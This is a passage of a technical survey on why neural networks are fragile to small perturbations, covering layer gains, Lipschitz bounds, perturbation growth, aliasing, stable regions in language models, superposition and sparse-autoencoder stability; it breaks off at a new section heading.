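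Skip connections add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). The rule for sums in Luo and colleagues' survey implies that the block's largest gain is at most 1 plus the largest gain of f. If f has a largest gain of 0.1, the block's gain lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for every change, and after 20 blocks a change is between 12% and 670% of its original size. Without the skip connections, at most 10⁻²⁰ of it would remain. Skip connections therefore make deep networks much easier to train, but they also carry unwanted differences forward. Large language models use skip connections throughout. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of these models, describes each layer as adding two terms to a running total called the residual stream. A difference in that total persists unless a later term cancels it.

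### Where trained networks are steep

Training makes the weights depend on the data, and the gain then varies from one input to another. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this variation with a quantity from the study of chaotic systems. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a network with L layers is

λ = (1/L) log(largest singular value of J),

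which expresses the greatest possible stretching as an average rate per layer. A gain of 1.5 in every layer, for example, corresponds to λ = 0.41. Negative values mean that all small changes shrink.

In one experiment, small tanh networks learned to tell whether a point in a plane lies inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was high along the circle and low elsewhere. The stretching was almost entirely across the circle, while changes along it faded with depth. The exponent was high there because the output must go from −1 to +1 between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary, and the closer these points are, the steeper the function has to be. Adding layers increased the total stretching only until it was enough to produce this change in output. In very wide networks, the contrast between the circle and its surroundings faded, perhaps because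 such networks can separate the classes by spreading the inputs out in a high-dimensional space.

Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, using a network with 16 hidden layers of only 20 units each. The exponent was small or negative for typical digits and larger between the clusters of different digits. The network misclassified inputs with large exponents more often. They then perturbed a 9 step by step until the network labelled it a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side.

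Some steepness is unavoidable, since any classifier has to change its answer somewhere. A network becomes fragile when the steep zone is much closer to ordinary images than the nearest real image of another class is, as with the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. The flat start of the path from 9 to 4 also shows that a network can be more fragile than the Jacobian at the original image suggests, because the gain may rise along the path.

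### How much steeper training makes a network

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied how a network's Lipschitz constant, its largest possible gain, changes during training. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard and infeasible for large networks, so they tracked lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound is the largest gain at any training example, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' largest gains.

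On MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional analogue of the MNIST digit dataset, training greatly increased the Lipschitz constant, or maximum steepness, of a network with 256 units per hidden layer. The constant's lower bound rose 63-fold and its upper bound 66-fold. In a network with 65,536 units per hidden layer, the bounds rose 40-fold and 10-fold, respectively. Part of such a rise can be harmless, because multiplying all class scores by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing any answer. But the constant also grew during training with squared error, which ties the outputs to fixed targets, so growing scores are probably not the whole explanation.

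Storm's group also found that training moved the distribution of Lyapunov exponents towards a centre near zero, however large the initial weights were. This is still compatible with Khromov and Singh's measurement, because they recorded the single steepest example, while Storm's group looked at the whole distribution, which included large positive values near the boundary.

For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer ImageNet network, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher than the lower bound. The upper bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. Overestimates that compound across layers could produce a gap this large. If the layer-by-layer method overstates the gain by a factor of 6.3 in each of 50 layers, the product is too high by a factor of about 10⁴⁰.

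Several checks suggest that the true maximum gain is near the lower bound, at least for inputs that resemble the data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the largest gain at a million densely spaced points was 144. For an 18-layer ImageNet network, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the highest gains to look for even higher ones. The gains shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. Their explanation is that a network is steepest near its decision boundary, which lies close to the training images. These checks don't limit the gain on inputs unlike any photograph. Measuring the gain across all of ImageNet requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 × 150,528 entries, and takes nearly as much computation as training the network.

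### Following a change through a trained network

Singular values show how much a change could grow. Other researchers have compared each layer's activations for an ordinary image and its perturbed copy to see how much particular changes actually grow.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of how changes grow from layer to layer in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, while trying to remove adversarial perturbations from images. They divided the change in each layer's activations by the size of the clean activations, so that layers with different scales could be compared. In Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the relative change caused by adversarial perturbations grew steadily through the layers and ended far larger than the change caused by random noise.

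The group trained a second network, a denoiser, to restore the original pixels of attacked images. For attacks with a limit of 16/255, it reduced the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer until it was nearly as large as the original perturbation would have become. When the same denoiser processed clean images, it altered them by 0.0150 on average, yet accuracy only fell from 76.7% to 75.3%. Changes of nearly equal size thus had very different effects, depending on their direction.

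They then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. The denoised images differed from the originals even more than the attacked images did, but accuracy rose to 69.2%. The attacks did not take the denoiser into account, and Xie, Wu and colleagues later noted in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that attackers who account for such pixel-level defences can get around them. This weakens the method as a defence but does not affect the measurements of growth.

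Xie and colleagues also displayed activations from the middle of a ResNet-50. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, strong activations were on the meaningful parts of the picture, but for a perturbed copy that the network labelled "space heater", they also appeared across irrelevant areas. One possible source of this stray activity is interference between overlapping features, which later layers can pass on and add to. Xie's group found the stray activity hard to measure because networks with different designs or training have activations on different scales.

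In a case study in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Cao, Liu and colleagues looked for the layer where a misclassification begins. For each image, they identified the smallest set of units that preserves the network's answer. They then compared the sets for a panda image and a perturbed panda image that the network classified as a monkey. The sets diverged at a layer where units that normally respond to the outline of the panda's ear failed to do so. Units in later layers then responded as if to a monkey's face. The case study covers only one misclassified image and relies on a person's interpretation of what the units detect.

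Whether a change appears to grow can depend on how it is measured. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (Yoon, Kim and Jang, 2019) traced 1,000 images through five networks using two measures. Euclidean distance, divided by the number of activations, stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and rose sharply in the final fully connected layer. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths, changed in the convolutional layers of four networks and nearly vanished at the end. In the fifth, ResNet V2-50, the difference in direction persisted and the Euclidean distance was relatively small.

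The network's answer can change even when the cosine distance at the end is near zero. Multiplying all class scores by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest, so a changed answer requires some change of direction, but that change can be slight. The averages also include many failed attacks. In the weakest set, the networks still classified 91% to 99% of the perturbed images correctly. Unlike Liao's group, Yoon and colleagues did not divide by the size of the clean activations, so their Euclidean distances also rise wherever a layer produces larger numbers.

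### A few large shifts

The most systematic comparison is by Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*. They used four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). At each stage k, they measured the squared change per dimension,

d_k = ‖change in the activations‖² / (number of activations),

and defined the amplification between two stages as d_{k+1}/d_k, with a tiny constant added to the denominator. For comparison, they measured the amplification of harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) and set a limit for each step at the mean plus three standard deviations.

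Averaged over the twelve combinations, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. Nearly all images perturbed by repeated small gradient steps exceeded a limit, while about 76% did when perturbed by a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for less conspicuous perturbations. In attacked images, the largest amplification made up 70% of the sum of all amplifications on average, ranging from 51% to 90% across networks.

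These figures can make the effect look more dramatic than it is, because the measure is squared and the share is a fraction of the summed amplifications. The ResNets in the study have eight steps. If seven of them left the change per dimension as it was and one made it four times larger, the amplifications would be seven ones and a 16, and the largest would make up 16/23 of the sum, or 70%. Dividing by the number of activations can also inflate the figures. If a final layer turned 512 activations into ten scores and kept the Euclidean length of the change the same, its gain would be 1, but its amplification on this measure would be about 51. Counting how often images exceed the limits from harmless changes corrects for this, but the 70% figure has no such correction. On CIFAR-10, the largest amplification was in fact most often at the step to the class scores.

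The crops and flips are also imperfect comparisons, because they alter many pixels heavily from the start, which leaves less room for growth; noise is a fairer comparison. Yun and colleagues ran a related test that combined the largest amplification with a measure of how unstable the output was, and they set the threshold using noise alone. The test flagged 80% of attacked images and 5% of noisy ones, so the contrast does not depend entirely on crops and flips.

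The step with the largest amplification varied widely. For CIFAR-100 it was between late convolutional stages, for the ImageNet ResNets between the last two residual stages, and for the ImageNet VGG networks between the pixels and the first stage. Yun and colleagues present concentrated growth as an empirical pattern that depends on the setting. Their results are evidence against every layer contributing equally, as in the example of a constant gain of 1.5, but they do not show that all networks share one weak layer.

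### Shifting a picture by one pixel

Some sensitivity to small changes comes from how networks reduce the size of images, and it appears even when nobody searches for a harmful change. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel. A person cannot see the difference, although pixel values near sharp edges can change a lot. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the shift changed ResNet-50's top answer in up to 29% of cases. With ordinary crops, which resemble the training images, it changed the answer in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network.

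Downsampling can make a convolutional network sensitive to small shifts. Convolutional layers apply the same weights to every patch, so without downsampling, moving the picture should just move the pattern of activations and leave their average over all positions unchanged. But to save computation, many layers keep only every second position in each direction. For example, a unit type might respond only when an eye is exactly in the centre of its patch. If the eye falls on a position that the network keeps, the response is strong, but if the picture moves by one pixel, the response falls on a discarded position and disappears.

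This is a case of aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films. According to the sampling theorem, one can reconstruct a signal from regular samples only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Azulay and Weiss proved that if a layer's pattern of activations varies smoothly enough to meet this condition, the sum of the activations kept after downsampling is the same wherever the object is. A pattern with sharp, isolated peaks violates the condition. In InceptionResNetV2, repeated downsampling leaves about one position for every 60 × 60 pixels of the input, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss cite a 2019 study by Richard Zhang confirming that networks are stable when the shift is a multiple of the total downsampling factor.

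Instability to small shifts accumulates with depth. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, and those trained on later layers changed it more often. In one example, the older VGG16, which has blurrier late activations, kept its overall response when the image shifted, while two newer networks had sharper activations that nearly vanished after some shifts.

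Engineers normally prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before downsampling it. This only partly works in networks, because ReLU cuts the signal off at zero after each blur, which creates new sharp edges. Training on shifted copies also helps partly, but the networks learned to tolerate shifts only in pictures that resemble the training images, which tend to show objects at typical sizes and positions.

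### Stable regions in language models

In language models, some changes to internal activations have surprisingly little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied this in OLMo and Qwen2, two families of open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They took two prompts, recorded the residual stream vector after the first layer at the last word of each, and replaced the first prompt's vector with a mixture of the two. Then they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activations moved as they increased the second vector's share from 0 to 100%.

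Two prompts described a house at the end of a street, but one ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", so the model predicts different next words for them. Mixing a little of the second prompt's vector into the first's changed the output almost not at all. Around the halfway point, the output abruptly moved most of the way to the second prompt's result, then levelled off. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a roughly even rate. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they make finer distinctions.

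Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where a model's output barely depends on the exact activations, separated by narrow boundaries where the output changes quickly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the transitions were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights showed almost straight lines, so training creates the regions. These stable regions are much larger than the linear regions that ReLU-like units create. On the way from one prompt to the other, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign, but the output made only one big jump. Starting from the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

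Heimersheim and Mendel had reported similar plateaus in GPT-2 earlier in 2024. Janiak's group also saw the pattern in Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

Flat regions with steep borders resemble the low exponents and ridges that Storm and colleagues mapped in small classifiers. In both cases, training made the response less even, so that one change has almost no effect and another of the same size alters the output. The experiments with language models do not show how much the plateaus protect against an attacker, because Janiak's group moved the activations only towards those of other prompts and did not use gradients to search for the nearest boundary. Researchers use such gradient searches to find very close boundaries in image networks.

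## Interference between features that share the same neurons

A layer's gain measures how much a change grows but does not explain why a faint change to a picture of a truck makes a network detect a car. One proposed explanation is that networks store features in overlapping directions, so small changes to many unrelated features add up to a false reading of the car feature.

### Reading one feature among many

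A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m, so a layer can hold far more than m features if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. One sign of superposition is that single units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, but this is not proof. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also produces such units, without any overlap between the features.

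As before, let the features in an image have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, now all of length 1. A later layer can read feature j by taking a weighted sum of the activations with Wⱼ as the weights, which gives

Wⱼ·φ(x) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ),

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference, in which each of the other features contributes its strength times its overlap with feature j.

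Suppose 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, an angle of about 84°. If a perturbation can move every feature by at most 0.05, the target's reading can shift by as much as 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55, eleven times the 0.05 possible without overlap. The small shifts add up as they do in Goodfellow's sum over pixels, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

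As with pixels, the result depends on how one limits the perturbation. If the combined change to all the features is limited to a Euclidean length of 0.05, the largest shift is 0.05 × √(1² + 100 × 0.1²), or about 0.07, which is only √2 times the shift for a feature without overlaps. In general, if a layer stores k features in m dimensions, the sum under the root averages at least k/m, so the average squared shift grows at least in proportion to the number of features per dimension. The sum in this example is 2, about the same as for 100 features spread evenly over 50 dimensions. Both calculations assume that an attacker can change each feature separately, which pixel changes may not allow.

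Natural inputs rarely cause large interference because features are sparse. Most pictures contain no whiskers, wheels or text. Suppose that each of the 100 other features appears independently in 1% of pictures, with a strength of 1. On average, one of them is active and adds 0.1 to the target's reading. If the unit that reads the target has a bias of −0.3, ReLU turns any total reading up to 0.3 into zero, so interference alone produces an output only when at least four features are active, which happens in about 2% of pictures. The bias also reduces a true reading of 1 to 0.7. The chosen perturbation, however, shifts the reading by 0.55, enough to overcome the bias, even though it moves no feature by more than 0.05.

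Gorton and Lewis compare this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Compressed sensing guarantees recovery with high probability under random conditions, but not against an adversary. They also argue that the problem compounds with depth, because false activations in one layer are inputs to the next, where an attacker can arrange for them to interfere again.

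### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with ReLU at the output. With two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles, when every feature was always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

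In an opposite pair, two features point in opposite directions along the same line. If only one is active, the other's reading is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so both can be read correctly.

In the same networks, superposition gives an attacker more inputs to exploit. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends only on that feature, so its weights on the inputs are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, small nonzero weights replace the zeros, so an attacker can also alter the reconstruction by changing the other inputs. More training data would not remove these weights, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited.

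Elhage's group tested perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient searches struggled at very high sparsity because most output units were at zero and had no slope, so the group calculated the worst perturbation for each feature directly from the weights. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The group hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial perturbations in practice, because other compelling explanations already existed.

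Gorton and Lewis went further and argued that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained 30 toy networks that compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, and these two measures had a correlation of about 0.99 under Elhage's type of attack. With an ordinary gradient step, started from a slightly noisy input to avoid flat regions, vulnerability also rose but dipped when features formed opposite pairs. The dip fits the interference mechanism, because raising one feature of a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero.

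Varying sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, so this experiment alone cannot separate their effects. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network look more robust, because fewer units are active to pass a change along. They also tested the reverse by training on perturbed inputs at fixed sparsity, which made the networks more robust and lowered the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

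Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the reduction in superposition in similar toy networks and found that the adversarially trained ones stored fewer features. Elhage's group had also briefly tried adversarial training, but eliminating superposition took perturbations 80% as long as the input.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

In a toy network, researchers choose the features, so they can count how many the network stores. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one feature.

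Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder has more to model and more overlap to separate when a layer has more features.

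They could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarial training might, for example, also confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features in those dimensions overlapped as much as before. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested for such confounds. They also cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's entries. In that study, adversarial training raised the estimate for simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity and lowered it for complex tasks or restricted capacity.

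Gorton and Lewis also counted active dictionary entries for attacked images. In the last stage of the network, perturbations made with repeated gradient steps raised the average from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. In the earlier stages, the factor was between 1.1 and 1.4. Perturbations made with a single gradient step left the count in the last stage almost unchanged, at 128. Interference that accumulated with depth would explain why repeated steps had a larger effect in the last stage. But a perturbation that moved activations into an unusual region for another reason could also raise the count, since a dictionary fitted to ordinary images may need more entries to describe an unusual vector.

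### Calculating the perturbation from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlaps determine which perturbations succeed. They designed a task in which the correct answer can be computed after any perturbation. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix E, then scores each class along its own direction w. If m is smaller than k, some class directions must overlap.

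A perturbation δ moves the compressed vector by Eδ, so it changes the lead of a target class t over the original class s by (w_t − w_s)·Eδ. For a fixed length of δ, this change is largest when

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The trained networks wrote each class's evidence into the compressed vector along nearly the same direction they used to read it. The best perturbation therefore changes the evidence for any class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s), the overlap between class i's direction and the direction of the attack.

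In an example from the paper, three classes share two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If the third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the best perturbation doesn't change the evidence for that class. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the best perturbation lowers that evidence by 1.41 for every unit it takes from class 1 and adds to class 2. The evidence then changes most for the third class, which is neither the original answer nor the attacker's target. This may help explain why adversarial perturbations look so arbitrary.

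Stevinson's group compared the formula with perturbations found by repeated gradient steps. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. But in a linear network, the gradient of the lead is exactly Eᵀ(w_t − w_s), so a good gradient search should find that direction with or without superposition. In a 2026 replication, the match persisted even when the class directions had room to be perpendicular, although the attacks failed in that case.

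Varying the overlap gives stronger evidence. When m equalled k, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. They also increased the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table compares the resulting robust accuracy with that in the replication.

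| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The main result held up, as robust accuracy fell with crowding in every column. The replicators attribute their higher figures in two dimensions to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000). In five dimensions, they mostly found lower robust accuracy than the original, which they attribute to a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes this attack, but the released code did not implement it. The replication only partly supported a secondary claim, that five dimensions are safer than two at the same level of crowding once classes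 outnumber dimensions. The original figures showed this clearly, but the replication found it only at four classes per dimension.

The replicators also obtained a cosine similarity of 1.00 in all three settings, probably because they let the search run to the end instead of stopping at the first wrong answer. For a stricter comparison, they kept only the random directions that fooled the network. These had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the formula, so a successful perturbation has to resemble the optimum somewhat, especially in few dimensions.

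### Why a perturbation might transfer

The formula may also help explain why a perturbation made for one network can fool another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together does not change their overlaps, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best perturbations, even if their individual units are very different.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which kinds of evidence tend to occur together. When the inputs were independent, the class directions were arranged differently in each training run, and only 5% of perturbations transferred between runs. When classes occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, almost every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If the same happens in image networks, it would help explain why Szegedy's perturbations transferred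 between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, since both halves contain the same correlations.

The replicators found the same trend but explained the shared arrangements differently. Stevinson's group proposed that features that often occur together move towards right angles, which keeps them from interfering. The replicators saw this only in layers with spare capacity. In layers with little capacity, these features instead moved towards each other until they shared a single direction.

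### Vision transformers

To see whether the pattern appears in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer of m units before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the pixel perturbation pushed towards each class, according to the gradients, with how much that class's direction overlapped with w_t − w_s. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have raised the agreement automatically.

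On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 with two units and fell to 0.81, 0.59 and 0.16 with three, five and ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33, when a ResNet-50's layer widened from two units to ten, although that model was 94.5% accurate with two units. The trend therefore does not depend on the narrow layers' poor accuracy, which was 59% for the two-unit transformer.

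Part of this correlation comes from the design, however. With two units, two numbers determine all ten class scores, and any successful attack has to move those numbers roughly from the original class towards the target. That movement almost completely determines the effect on the other eight classes. With ten units, an attack can reach the target in many more ways, so the correlation should be lower even if overlap were not the cause of the fragility.

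Robust accuracy is a more direct test, and it hardly changed. At an L∞ limit of 2/255, it was 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Stevinson's group points out that accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images rose from 50% to 77% over the same range, so the fragility cannot be just a general lack of capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer barely protected these networks, whereas removing it in the toy task had stopped every attack. Overlap in earlier layers might account for the remaining fragility, but the experiment did not vary it.

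Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. But the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds, and a stronger penalty on the weights made Szegedy's linear digit classifiers harder to fool.

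Accurate networks do not always arrange their class directions in the same way either. When the group started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that differed from run to run. The other transformers probably shared arrangements because they all confused the same classes with one another. Overlap between class directions could not explain transfer for the more accurate networks.

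### How far the explanation reaches

The toy experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile, but not that it is necessary. Szegedy's digit classifier with no hidden layers was easy to fool even though it had only ten class directions in 784 input dimensions and so did not need superposition. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is not necessary for fragility. An attacker uses whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation, and they suggest that superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is scarce and a secondary one elsewhere.

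It is hard to estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability, because nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-size network. Researchers can widen a layer to reduce it, but that also gives the network more capacity and may lead it to learn more features. Gorton and Lewis therefore claim only that superposition is one cause, though they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one. They list several known facts it would explain, such as the transfer of adversarial examples between networks and the loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training. Other theories also predict these facts, including the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns.

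In a 2023 online debate, one researcher argued that narrow layers should have more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Another participant saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow network if both networks learn the same features and have the same total number of units. The first researcher replied that a narrow layer still has to carry more information per unit than a wide one. The disagreement depends on whether one measures superposition layer by layer or across the whole network, and on how many layers need to represent each feature at once, which neither side had measured.

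The critic also objected to Elhage's measure of features per dimension, which adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of dimensions. In a classifier, one can often scale up the weights without changing any answer, which would inflate the measure. But Elhage's toy networks use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so scaling them would distort the output. The measure is therefore meaningful for those networks but not for ordinary classifiers. Another objection still stands, which is that a network that learns more features may be easier to fool simply because an attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap.

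### Sparse-autoencoder readings of language models

Sparse autoencoders are also a popular tool for listing the concepts active in a language model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how stable these lists are by changing one token (a word or piece of a word) in short texts and comparing the most active dictionary entries before and after. They used autoencoders for three open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion.

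Replacing one word with a synonym left between 66% and 73% of the most active entries in place. A token chosen using gradients left only about 20% to 30% in place in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a similar attack could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. Li's group succeeded about 90% of the time when they tried to switch off particular entries, but synonyms never switched any of the selected entries on or off.

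The language models themselves seemed much less affected. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because many different activation vectors can lead to the same yes-or-no classification, whereas the overlap measure counts every entry that changes. The classifier results show that broad meaning survived, but the activations may still have changed substantially.

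How an autoencoder selects entries can magnify a small change. A common type, TopK, scores every entry and keeps only the k highest, so an entry just above the cutoff can drop out when another entry's score rises slightly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often entries stay active when the text is paraphrased. In the eighth layer of GPT-2, entries closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

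When Huang's group made the autoencoders larger, the average chance that a rare entry (one active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) would survive a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common entries, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. The main cause was a larger k, which improved the reconstruction but put more entries close to the cutoff; dictionary size made little difference. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rare entries' average from 0.645 to 0.497. Some of these losses may be correct, since a rare entry might represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removed. An extra training term that keeps active entries ranked above their closest competitors recovered about 9 percentage points.

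Readings can also change when the text stays the same. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that separate sparse autoencoder training runs on the same model are likely to produce different dictionaries. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the entries that differ between runs tend to be active less often, and their descriptions more often refer to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation.

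Some tests of autoencoders give similar scores whether or not the dictionary was trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for a Gemma 2 model were tested on detecting known concepts from a single entry. Those whose dictionary directions stayed frozen during training scored 0.669, and fully trained ones scored 0.721. But the frozen ones explained only 43% of the variance in reconstruction, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones. Gorton and Lewis's main result for ResNet-18 relies on reconstruction error, so this weakness affects it less than it affects their count of active entries.

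## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that small perturbations cause mistakes because the perturbed picture really does contain what the network detects. In their account, photographs carry faint patterns that predict the label well, training makes networks rely on them, and a small perturbation can replace one class's pattern with another's. Interference between overlapping features is a different possible explanation, in which the network detects something that is not in the picture.

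### Useful and robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E is the average over all images and their labels.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the size limit. It still agrees with the label on average after the worst perturbation of every image.
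- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and the second average falls below zero, so that under attack it points to the wrong class.

Suppose a faint checkerboard runs through photographs of cats (+1) and dogs (−1). Its strength, defined as half the difference in brightness between its two sets of squares, averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a spread of 0.005 within each class. After scaling, the feature's usefulness is 0.89. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel can shift the strength by 0.031, which lowers that value to −1.9. Now consider a pattern twenty times stronger, such as light above and dark below, with averages of ±0.2 and a spread of 0.1. It is exactly as useful, but the same perturbation lowers its value only from 0.89 to 0.75. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor this stronger pattern over the checkerboard, even though nobody would notice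 the checkerboard.

### Removing the faint patterns

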